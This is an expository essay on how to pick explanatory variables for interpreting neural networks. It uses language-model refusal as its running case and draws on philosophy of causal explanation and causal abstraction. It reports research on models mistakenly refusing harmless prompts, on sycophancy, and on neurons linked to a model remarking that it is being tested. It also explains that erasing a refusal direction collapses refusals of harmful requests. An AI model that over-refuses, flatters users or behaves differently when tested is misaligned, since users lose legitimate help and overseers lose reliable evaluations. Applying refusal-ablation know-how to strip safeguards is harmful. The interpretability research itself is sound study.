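# Choosing explanatory variables for neural networks when access to their internals is limited

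## What has to be chosen, and what limits the choice

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers (the weights) that govern those steps. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone who has the weights can write out the whole calculation, but it involves billions of multiplications and has no terms for danger, politeness or the meaning of a word. A usable explanation has to be much shorter, and has to state what the network does and why using a small number of quantities, called explanatory variables, that can each take different values.

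Candidate variables range from the words of the prompt to single numbers inside the network, and researchers have not settled on one kind. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of work that explains language models through their internal parts, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) observe that studies often leave their basic causal units undefined. Their opening example is a model that refuses a user's request. The cause might be a concept of toxicity inside the model or a superficial correlate of toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that relies on the concept is much more likely to behave well on untested requests.

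A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. For each token, a layer outputs a vector, an ordered list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens through a set of heads that work in parallel, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which continues into the next layer. A unit is any part of this structure, or pattern within it, that someone claims carries an explanatory variable.

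### One refusal in four vocabularies

The simplest explanation of why a chatbot refuses a harmless question refers only to the words in the question. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took benign prompts that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, whereas replacing an inert word changed them by at most 2 points. So "it refused because of that word" is true but incomplete, and it can be used to predict that a reworded question will get an answer more often. The corresponding fixes are to rephrase the question or to train the model on safe requests that contain alarming words.

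The explanatory variable could also be a neuron or a group of neurons. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports that changing a single neuron can sometimes switch a whole behaviour, including refusal. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) switched off about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The format of 80% of the responses changed, but the model complied only three times, always with a disclaimer. Those neurons control how the model refuses but have little effect on whether it refuses. A developer could edit them to make refusals politer, but this probably wouldn't make refusals less frequent.

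A third vocabulary treats a layer's vector as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of many neurons. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations over prompts that call for a refusal and subtract the average over benign prompts. The result, scaled to length one, is *r*. If *x* is the activations on some input, replacing *x* with *x* + α*r* pushes the model towards refusing, with a strength set by α, and replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* erases the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes such a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, from dangerous requests to ones too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly, but pushing along any of them had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The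 choice of direction mainly affected the manner of refusing. Erasing the safety direction is an imprecise way to correct the chatbot's mistake, because it took refusals of benign prompts close to zero but also made refusals of harmful prompts collapse.

A circuit is a set of parts and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced the refusal direction in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, back to the connections that build it up and forward to those that carry its effect to the output. After they erased the direction, restoring 699 of 260,956 candidate connections recovered 98.8% of the lost value along it. Researchers can use a circuit to predict what damaging a particular connection will do, which they can't do with the direction alone, and to find places for a local edit.

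These accounts can all be true of one refusal, because they describe different stages and groupings of the same calculation. In the model that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, the late MLP blocks produced 73% of the shift that a harm word causes along the direction that the researchers studied. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), replacing an MLP block's output on a benign prompt with its output on a harmful one generally increased the evidence for refusal at the end of the network.

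Problems arise when someone reads more into a unit than the experiment supports. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changes when a model remarks, in its written reasoning, that it seems to be taking a test. Holding 5,000 such neurons at their ordinary level nearly eliminated the remarks. In one model, QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in responses that had never contained such a remark. The neurons' outputs included a component along the refusal direction, and leaving that component unchanged restored about half of the lost refusals. Labeling these units "test-recognition neurons" would have hidden their effect on refusals.

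Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the one the model uses to produce it. For refusal, the two were largely the same. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, steering along a direction roughly halved the measured behaviour, but that direction accounted for less than a third of the change produced by an ordinary instruction to be sycophantic.

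### Interventions and causal models

Most of these experiments are interventions, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and observes what follows. A common kind is activation patching, which work on causal abstraction calls an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies a unit's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), copying one attention head's output from an answered prompt into a refused one undid the mistaken refusal in only 3 of 49 cases, even for the strongest heads, which suggests that refusal depends on many parts at once.

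Mueller and colleagues measure the importance of a unit *Z* by its indirect effect. Let *m* be some number computed from the output, such as the probability of a refusal. Then

IE = *m*(*x*, with *Z* = *z*) − *m*(*x*, with *do*(*Z* = *z′*)),

where *z* is the value *Z* takes by itself on input *x*, and *do* marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The choice of *z′* matters. Zero, an average over many inputs and the value from one contrasting input can each pick out different units as important.

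A structural causal model represents such dependencies as a set of variables, with an equation for each that specifies how it depends on the others. Suppose *H* is 1 when a request is harmful, *W* is 1 when it contains an alarming word, and *R* is 1 when the model refuses. Two candidate equations are *R* = *H* and *R* = *W*. If harmful requests always contain alarming words and harmless ones never do, observation alone cannot distinguish the two. Rewording a harmful request to ask for the same thing without the alarming word can distinguish them, because the model will still refuse if *R* = *H* but not if *R* = *W*. The results of Zhang and colleagues rule out the pure form of *R* = *H*, but the partial effects they found do not establish *R* = *W*.

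The network already amounts to a causal model, with an equation for every neuron. It is hard to find a much smaller model that still corresponds to what happens inside the network. The theory of causal abstraction formally defines when a smaller model does so.

### The units in use

Mueller and colleagues call a unit a mediator because it stands between input and output. They compare mediators by how fine-grained they are, whether they form a causal bottleneck, and whether they belong to the model itself or come from a separate learned tool.

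Full layers are coarse, native to the model and easy to search because there are so few of them. But each layer is a bottleneck through which everything must pass, so replacing its entire output with its output on another input makes the model behave exactly as though it had received that other input. This limits a layer's use for explanation, because the replacement doesn't show how the layer encodes anything.

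Neurons are fine-grained units that a researcher can examine one by one, but many respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads are fewer but have the same problem, and when one is disabled, others may compensate. Sets of neurons can capture what single neurons miss, but the search grows exponentially because *n* neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets.

Directions often match human concepts better. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, and they often take it to be a direction. There are infinitely many directions, so a separate tool has to find the interesting ones. A probe is a simple model that learns from labelled examples to read a property off the activations, so somebody must first guess the property. Mueller and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that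 it tracked black and white pieces, but later work found that it tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", switching every turn. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It doesn't require an initial guess, but people or other models have to label the directions afterwards. Either tool may pick up something the original model never uses.

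The survey by Mueller and colleagues recommends different variables for different purposes. To explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, they would start with directions from unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders. To test a hypothesis, they favour subspaces of several dimensions. To locate or edit a behaviour, neurons or whole layers may be enough. The first recommendation applies "in the absence of compute restrictions", and all of them require access to the model's internals.

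### What an investigator can see and change

Access comes in degrees, and each further degree can exclude some explanations that the previous one leaves standing.

1. Text in and text out. The investigator writes prompts and reads replies. The synonym swap runs at this level, although Zhang and colleagues used activations to choose which word to swap. When they guessed by hand at words whose addition would lower refusal, all six classes of guesses failed.
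2. Token probabilities. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B Instruct gave the opening token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while on harmless ones the likeliest opening, "Here", reached only 0.26. Liu and colleagues subtract the average score of typical complying openings from that of typical refusing ones, and the sign of the difference matched what the model went on to do on 94–100% of harmful prompts.
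3. Some activations. Zhang and colleagues found their direction by reading one late layer at the last two tokens before the reply.
4. All activations. Feng and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons of every layer, which no partial reading would have allowed.
5. Changing activations, as in steering and patching.
6. Weights and gradients. Weights reveal what a neuron adds to the residual stream whenever it is active. A gradient states how much the output would change for a tiny change in each activation, and so approximates the effect of patching every unit at once.

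The order is rough. For example, a developer could let outsiders steer a model along a few directions without showing them any activations.

### Why access runs short

Sometimes the developer withholds the internals. With many commercial models, outsiders get only text and perhaps some token probabilities, while the company's own staff can look at everything. Most of the results above come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and OLMo model families, whose weights anyone can download.

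Limited compute constrains the staff as well. Patching every unit separately takes one run of the network per unit for each input, and there are too many combinations of units to test them all. Gradients reduce the separate runs to about one forward and one backward pass, but they give a local approximation that is not always accurate. According to Liu and colleagues, they also use roughly three times as much memory as forward passes alone. Liu and colleagues' own method ranks neurons with two forward passes per prompt, then uses about 150 more to check the result by intervention.

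In other cases, researchers have all the activations but no tool that measures the variable of interest. Joad and colleagues had the activations of Qwen-7B-Chat but found no public sparse autoencoder for that exact version, so they left the model out of that part of their analysis. More funding would solve this problem, but it might not solve the one that Feng and colleagues met when they tried to measure whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Their probe distinguished test texts from deployment texts well above chance but far from perfectly, and they acknowledge that treating its score as a measure of awareness assumes that the probe captures the right thing. The usual tools may also miss some features because of their shape. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the days of the week, which language models encode as a circle in two dimensions.

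A developer's permission removes only the first of these obstacles.

### Five views on how to choose

Philosophers of causal explanation offer general criteria. For example, intervening on a variable should change the outcome, and the variable should carry neither more nor less detail than the outcome depends on. Proponents of causal abstraction accept a set of variables when interventions on a simple causal model and the corresponding interventions on the network give matching results. Others expect networks to have their own natural units, which research has to discover, at the mesoscale between single neurons and the behaviour of the whole model. Another view is that people have to decide how to define a variable such as "refusal" or "harm", and that measuring the network cannot settle the definition. Some hold that investigators should explain a network using variables they can measure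 and change.

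## Criteria from the philosophy of causal explanation

### Explaining through interventions

Most criteria that philosophers now discuss for choosing explanatory variables come from interventionism, the theory of causation James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on *X* would change *Y*. The intervention must set *X* independently of its usual causes, and it may affect *Y* only through *X*.

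An explanation of why *Y* took a particular value has two parts: the value that *X* actually had, and a dependence *Y* = *f*(*X*) that correctly gives the values *Y* would have taken under interventions on *X*. At least one of those interventions must change the value of *Y*. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of a man who sneezes in direct sunlight. To explain one of his sneezes, it is enough to say that he was in direct sunlight and that changing his exposure would have changed whether he sneezed. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it lets people answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different.

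Almost anything with at least two possible values can be a variable. "The prompt contains an alarming word" qualifies, but so does "the prompt contains an alarming word or has an odd number of letters". In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) assumes that some choices are better than others for causal analysis and tries to explain why.

Woodward argues that which variables are better depends on a broad goal, such as prediction or causal explanation, and not on a researcher's personal preference. Once the goal is fixed, the system under study determines which variables serve it. Someone who picks variables because they predict well, and then treats the results as causal, will probably be wrong about what interventions would do. Researchers who rely on probes run this risk. Woodward also allows that two researchers may want to explain different things about one system, such as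 how single ion channels open in a nerve cell and how the cell's overall circuit lets it fire. He does not think this threatens objectivity.

### Woodward's criteria one by one

The values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. "Refuses", "complies" and "apologises" would be a poor set of values for a variable describing a chatbot's reply. A reply can apologise and comply at once, so whether it apologises should be a separate variable.

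The variables in a causal model should be free to vary separately. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, shows the problem with variables that can't, using the example of a man who cries loudly. He could not cry loudly without crying, but only because of what the words mean, and his crying does not cause him to cry loudly. For the same reason, a causal model shouldn't treat the average activation of a layer and the activation of every neuron in it as separate causes.

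An intervention on a variable should also have an unambiguous effect. The standard failure is total cholesterol, an example that Spirtes and Scheines introduced in 2004. Total cholesterol *T* is the sum of low-density cholesterol *L*, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol *H*, which protects against it. Suppose that the risk of disease is *D* = *aL* − *bH*, with *a* and *b* positive. Since *L* = *T* − *H*, setting the total to *t* gives

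*D* = *at* − (*a* + *b*)*H*.

The effect on risk of raising total cholesterol to *t* still depends on *H*, so it has no single value. Woodward uses the case to show that the problem is how the variables relate to one another. Total cholesterol is itself a clear quantity, and if both kinds of cholesterol had the same effect on the disease, there would be no reason to separate them.

Like total cholesterol, a network's value along a direction in activation space is a sum, in this case a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Many patterns of activation give the same sum, and they may affect the output differently. Steering and erasing avoid this ambiguity because they change the activations only along that direction. When the network runs normally, however, other components of the activations may change along with the value along that direction.

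Ambiguity can also come from the wording of a causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* discusses the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. Several manipulations could count as changing "being female", such as changing the name on an application or changing a person's sex at conception, and their effects on discrimination may differ. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has raised a similar worry about obesity. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) distinguishes cases where the effect of interest is ill-defined from cases where an intervention is unsuitable for identifying that effect. Dong argues that these cases call for different remedies, and that a variable may suit one study but not another.

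The number of variables can also change what counts as a cause. In Woodward's example, a train can reach its station by either of two tracks. If a model has one variable for the setting of the switch, changing it makes no difference to whether the train arrives, so the setting isn't a cause of the arrival. If the model instead has a variable for each track, and the train takes the right-hand one, the right-hand variable counts as a cause, because the arrival depends on it when the left-hand variable is held at its actual value of zero. The requirement that variables can be changed separately seems to favour the single variable here, since one train can't take both tracks.

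Another criterion is the causal Markov condition. Given the values of a variable's direct causes, anything the variable doesn't affect should give no further information about it. Falling air pressure, for example, both moves a barometer and brings a storm. Given the exact pressure, the barometer reading adds nothing to a forecast. But if a researcher records pressure only as "high" or "low", the reading will still carry information about the storm, and one may appear to cause the other.

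Woodward also prefers sparse models, in which few variables affect each other, to models in which every variable affects every other. Many different fully connected models can fit the same pattern of statistical independence, so nobody can tell which is right without other information. The refusal circuit that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced is sparse in this sense.

Finally, the relationships between the variables should be stable, meaning that they still hold when background conditions change. A relationship that holds only in a narrow range of circumstances may be the result of overfitting to accidental patterns in the data. A neuron that switched refusal on and off under one prompt template but had no effect under others would be a poor variable for explaining refusal in general.

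### Proportionality

None of this settles how detailed a variable should be. Proportionality, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, is supposed to do that. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet chip. Most people prefer to say that it pecked because the chip was red rather than because it was scarlet, since the exact shade made no difference.

Woodward turned this preference into a condition on explanations. An explanation should (a) convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different and (b) convey only that information, so that no two values of the cause variable lead to the same effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both parts. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" violates (a), because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip. A variable with a separate value for every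 shade violates (b), because it distinguishes between shades that have the same effect.

According to Blanchard, Woodward has since given up condition (b). Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had pointed out that it is implausibly strong. If *Y* is 6 both when *X* is 3 and when *X* is 22, saying that *X* was 3 seems to explain *Y* = 6 perfectly well, and saying that *X* was either 3 or 22 seems no better. On Woodward's revised version, explaining the peck with the full list of shades is no worse than explaining it with "red". I think this matters a good deal for networks, because proportionality then gives no reason to reject an explanation that lists every activation exactly.

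### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't do this job even with condition (b). A variable could have just two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value goes with a different effect and nothing false follows. Read literally, Woodward's definition makes this variable as proportional as one with the values "red" and "not red".

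For any event, we can pair the exact state of affairs that led to it with any equally detailed state that would have led to something else. For a refusal, the two values could be all the activations in the run that ended in refusal and all the activations in a single run that ended in compliance. Such a pair satisfies the definition but explains very little. Activation patching with one contrasting input uses pairs of this kind, though usually for one unit at a time.

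The variable "scarlet or cyan" leaves out all the other colours, so Franklin-Hall adds a requirement of exhaustivity, which she suspects Woodward had in mind all along. The variable should cover the full range of circumstances that would produce the effect or its absence. This requirement favours "red" over "scarlet", but it favours a list of alternative causes even more. Suppose that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled its chin, given it food or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Then the most exhaustive explanation is that the pigeon pecked because it saw a red target, or received food, or felt a tickle, or underwent electrical stimulation. The problem is general, because almost every event could have come about in several ways. An ecologist who wants to explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would have to cite a variable that also covers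 floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

Stability favours "red" over the long disjunction, which depends on more background conditions: red targets need light to have their effect, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. But Franklin-Hall shows that an explanation can be stable without being any less exhaustive, because one can write the background conditions into the variable, as in "a red target in good light with a working optic nerve, or food in moving air with...". The resulting variable is proportional, exhaustive and perfectly stable. Its counterpart for a chatbot would be "the model is in one of the situations in which it refuses", which nobody would accept as an explanation of a refusal.

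Franklin-Hall thinks the problem arises because interventionists admit too many variables. One remedy would be to admit only "natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. She is wary of this remedy because philosophers would probably just take their list of natural properties from existing science. It would help even less with neural networks, because researchers haven't yet agreed on the networks' basic units.

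### Two replies

Blanchard calls the task of finding the right level of detail the Goldilocks problem, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson, and he thinks interventionists can solve it. He argues that if the aim of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, then "red" contains all the information that "scarlet rather than cyan" does. Changing the chip to cyan is one way of making it non-red, and the "red" explanation also covers all the others.

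The long disjunction has no such advantage over "red". Intervening on it would mean controlling the colour, the tickling and the food all at once, so citing it leaves out the fact that changing the colour alone would have stopped the peck. Blanchard concludes that covering more cases is a virtue only when the cases are alternatives to one another, as colours are. It isn't clearly a virtue when they are distinct and could occur together.

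So far, "red" and the disjunction are tied. Blanchard breaks the tie with a principle he calls Specificity, which says that an explanation is better if it doesn't point to useless interventions. The disjunction suggests that preventing a tickle or withholding food might have stopped the peck, although neither would have made a difference that day.

The reply rests on two assumptions that someone might question. First, Blanchard needs a prior standard for which circumstances are distinct, and he uses logical and conceptual independence. This standard works well for colours and tickles but is harder to apply to a network, where the activations of any two neurons are logically independent, so almost any grouping of neurons combines distinct circumstances. Second, he considers only single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he accepts a list of all the causes as a perfectly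 appropriate answer. Much research on refusal concerns why models refuse in general, and his argument gives no reason to avoid long disjunctions in that case.

Blanchard reports a reply from Woodward that he considers compatible with his own. Woodward argues that red targets, tickling and food should have separate variables because each affects pecking by a different route. Blindfolding the pigeon would stop colour from affecting pecking but leave the other two routes intact, and a model that combined all three into one variable couldn't represent that.

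In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, Jennifer McDonald begins with requirements on the variables themselves. A variable must always take at least one of its values, which is her version of exhaustivity, and at most one, which she calls exclusivity. Whether it does depends on the "modal context", the set of possibilities that matter for the causal claim. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a scarlet paint chip. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan is not exhaustive in the ordinary context, because the chip might have been beige. But if the pigeon lives beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable meets both requirements, and the chip's being scarlet is a proportional cause of the peck.

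McDonald has to assume that every causal claim comes with a definite modal context, even when nobody states it, and she appeals to the conventions of conversation to support this. When someone says that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, listeners assume the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so they compare drinking it with not drinking it and ignore the possibility of eating the leaves. Neil McDonnell and Brad Weslake deny that such judgments depend on context in this way, because people agree about these examples even though the details are missing.

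Her constraints deal with the scarlet–cyan variable better than with the disjunction. The formal definitions don't rule out the disjunction, because its values, "any of these causes" and "none of them", are exclusive and exhaustive. But she also advises putting things that could occur together in separate variables, which counts against the disjunction and comes close to Blanchard's position.

For networks, the modal context is largely the range of inputs an investigator has in mind. A test set of bomb-making requests and cake recipes resembles the paint factory, because even superficial variables can correlate perfectly with refusal within it.

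### Possible in principle or in practice

Franklin-Hall also considers the philosopher John Campbell's proposal to limit the variables by preferring "control variables", the ones whose values people can currently manipulate. It is easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to them than by operating on their brain, and this might be why psychological explanations of behaviour seem better than physical ones. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on which tools exist at the time. And astrophysicists explain many things that nobody can manipulate.

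Woodward's definition of causation requires an intervention to be possible in principle, and Franklin-Hall, summarising his view, says that the intervention may be one that people can't carry out. Woodward also denies that experiments are the only way to find out whether *X* causes *Y*. A variable inside a network can therefore cause a refusal, and explain it, even if nobody has the means or the permission to change it. Marcellesi, in the conference abstract *Interventionism*, argues that the theory fails because of the kind of possibility it assigns to interventions, and that this problem is hard to solve.

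Woodward does, however, give practicability some weight in choosing variables. Other things being equal, he would have researchers use variables that they can actually manipulate and measure. He expects some philosophers to find this too "anthropocentric". He answers that working scientists already choose variables this way, and that this makes sense because people learn about causes by manipulating and measuring things. He adds that there are often physical reasons why people can control some quantities and not others. For instance, the pressure of a gas stays steady on a human timescale, while other quantities that one could define for the same gas do not.

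Woodward requires well-defined interventions and merely prefers practicable ones. Franklin-Hall had predicted that he would want to separate what people can intervene on from how they should best explain. This prediction is right about his definition of causation but only partly right about his choice of variables. Woodward's physical argument also applies to networks less well than the others. Whether an outsider can edit an activation often depends on whether a company has released the weights, which isn't a fact about how the network works. This weakens any argument that uses practicability to support a view about access.

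### Causes relative to a set of variables

If the choice of variables affects which causal claims are true, it might seem that causal claims should always mention the variables. Woodward's 2003 definitions did mention them. He defined *X* as a direct cause of *Y* with respect to a set of variables **V** if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while other interventions hold every other variable in **V** fixed.

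Suppose the variable set **V** contains only *W*, whether a prompt has an alarming word, and *R*, whether the model refuses. If swapping the word changes *R*, then *W* is a direct cause of *R*. Suppose we then add *P*, the network's value along its refusal direction, and the word affects *R* only through *P*. Swapping the word while holding *P* fixed doesn't change *R*, so *W* is no longer a direct cause. It is still a contributing cause, Woodward's more general notion, which also covers causes that work through intermediate variables.

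In 2008, Woodward changed the definition of a contributing cause so that it no longer refers to a set of variables. In *Variable Relativity of Causation Is Good*, Parkkinen (2022) argues that this change produces two notions of an unmediated cause. The two don't apply to exactly the same cases, yet within any given set of variables they never lead to different conclusions about what manipulating one thing would do to another. Interventionists are supposed to define causal concepts that help people reason about manipulation, so they have no use for a distinction that makes no difference to it. Parkkinen suggests that few people objected to the change because it seemed a harmless way to keep causal relations objective. Parkkinen considers several ways to remove the tension, rejects them all, and concludes that Woodward should have kept the original definition.

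On this view, causal claims depend on the choice of variables, but they are not arbitrary. Once an investigator has chosen the variables, the network determines whether intervening on one changes another. An investigator who works only with text and one who reads activations can disagree about whether a word directly causes a refusal, and both can be right relative to their own variables.

### Mechanisms and the parts of a network

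*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies related philosophical work on mechanisms to the question of how to divide a network into parts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain models through the causal processes inside them. In the philosophical literature, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. Researchers who identify a part therefore also have to show what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole.

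Behavioural evidence matters more than the contrast between "inner workings" and "mere behaviour" suggests, because algorithms that produce the same answers on ordinary inputs may fail in different ways. Williams and colleagues recommend experiments that map a model's unexpected behaviour in edge cases and look for patterns of breakdown, which can narrow down the possible mechanisms before anyone examines the model's internals. They also recommend combining these experiments with interventions on internal parts.

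They also reject the assumption that there is one correct level at which to divide a network. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by a smaller mechanism of ion channels. Neither description is more mechanistic than the other. The choice depends on the researcher's purpose, which for a neural network might be to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

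Franklin-Hall points out that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, a description that opens every black box always beats one that leaves them closed. It answers all the same questions, as well as questions about what would happen if the inner workings failed. For a neural network, the fully opened description is the complete calculation. Williams and colleagues avoid this result by judging a decomposition on how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They cite causal abstraction as a formal framework in which high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network can serve different explanatory goals.

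## Causal abstraction: testing a proposed set of units

### The choice of units as a hypothesis

Philosophical criteria can rule out some variables, but researchers still have to find out which parts of a particular network carry the rest. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat each way of dividing a network into units as a hypothesis about that network, which an experiment can show to be false. The units could be single activations, directions in activation space or whole components such as attention heads, and they don't pick one in advance.

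For many tasks, it is easy to write a simple algorithm in terms people understand and give a plausible account of how the network runs it. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such an account is true of the network's internals. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that researchers can test these accounts more strictly than similar claims about weather, brains or economies, because they can measure and change every activation exactly. Doing so requires full access to the network.

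### A simple model and a map to the network

A test needs a high-level model, which is a structural causal model with a few variables that people can understand. Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *z*, and outputs 2*a* + 2*b* + *z*. One hypothesis is that it computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then *y* = 2*s* + *z*. Another is that it computes *t* = 2*b* + *z* and then *y* = 2*a* + *t*. The two hypotheses differ only in the intermediate step and both give the right output for every input, so running the network on more inputs will never distinguish them.

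A test also needs an alignment map, which assigns each high-level variable to part of the network and specifies which activations correspond to which of the variable's values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such map combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They link two of these to the philosophers' criteria. Ignoring a variable is legitimate only if the remaining relationships are stable when it changes. Merging values can make a model proportional, as when all the shades that make a pigeon peck are merged into the single value "red".

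One of their examples is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its hidden neurons compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, replacing any negative result with zero, and the output is half their sum. A researcher can ignore the third neuron, merge the other two, and keep only whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The output is *x*₁ if this single yes-or-no variable is yes and *x*₂ if it is no.

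Write *N* for the network and *H* for the high-level model. *H* is an exact abstraction of *N* if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that the map covers,

τ(*N*ᵢ(*x*)) = *H*_ω(*i*)(τ(*x*)).

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the high-level variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The equation requires that intervening on the network and translating the resulting activations with τ gives the same values as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to the high-level model.

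### Interchange interventions and their score

Researchers test a proposed set of units with interchange interventions. They copy a unit's activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), make the matching swap in the high-level model, and compare the network's output with the high-level model's.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. The intermediate sum is 4 for the base input (1, 3, 5) and 9 for the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing 4 with 9 in the high-level model's run on the base input changes its output from 9 to 14. If copying one hidden neuron's activation from the source run into the base run also makes the network output 14, this is some evidence that the neuron carries the intermediate sum.

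Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the high-level model agree on ordinary inputs. Using different inputs makes the test stricter. According to the Stanford post, a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have imperfect IIA.

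The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of sources. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues work through a task in which a network receives two pairs of shapes and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources that each supply one variable.

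Researchers therefore usually test a sample, and how they choose it affects the score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, stresses that IIA is an average over a particular distribution of inputs and interventions. Swapping each high-level variable with probability 0.5 is a much more severe test than swapping each with probability 0.1, and an explanation could do well on one and badly on the other. Asiaee also recommends reporting confidence intervals. By the simplest bound in the paper, estimating IIA to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 interventions, a number the researcher must fix beforehand. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a different calculation. In Asiaee's experiments, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

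### When single neurons fail

Suppose that the network that outputs 2*a* + 2*b* + *z* has two hidden neurons:

*h*₁ = *s* + *z* and *h*₂ = *s* − *z*, where *s* = *a* + *b*,

*y* = 1.5*h*₁ + 0.5*h*₂ = 2*s* + *z*.

Take (1, 2, 4) as the base input and (5, 1, 2) as the source. For the base, *s* is 3 and *z* is 4. For the source, *s* is 6 and *z* is 2.

| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
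| Base | 7 | −1 | 10 |
| Source | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Base with the source's *h*₁ | 8 | −1 | 11.5 |
| Base with the source's *h*₂ | 7 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Base with the source's *s* | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Base with the source's *z* | 5 | 1 | 8 |

The high-level model predicts 2 × 6 + 4 = 16 for a swap of *s* and 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 for a swap of *z*. Swapping either neuron alone gives neither number, so neither neuron carries *s* or *z* by itself. A researcher who considered only single neurons might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent *s*. Each variable is spread over both neurons.

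*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with a network that computes whether two statements are both true. Its hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping a single neuron can give the wrong answer, but if the researcher first undoes the rotation, every swap gives the right one. The paper criticizes earlier work for assuming that each high-level variable would have a separate group of neurons.

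### What can count as a unit

If units don't have to be neurons, some other rule must limit what counts as a unit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require that setting two different units has the same effect in either order, and that when someone sets the same unit twice, only the second setting counts. A collection of interventions with both properties is called an intervention algebra.

This definition is not specific to neurons, and many kinds of unit satisfy it, including attention heads and orthogonal directions. The digits of a number also satisfy it, because the tens and units digits can be set in either order, even though a single number stores both. An operation that flips a value between 0 and 1 does not satisfy it, because flipping twice restores the original value.

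In the two-neuron network, the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂ meets the definition, and so does the pair *s* and *z*, but *h*₁ and *s* do not, because the result of setting both depends on the order. Starting from the base activations (7, −1), setting *h*₁ to 8 and then *s* to 6, with *z* held fixed in the second step, gives (10.5, 1.5). The opposite order gives (8, 2). This condition is close to Woodward's requirement that variables be free to vary separately, but here a researcher can check it by calculation.

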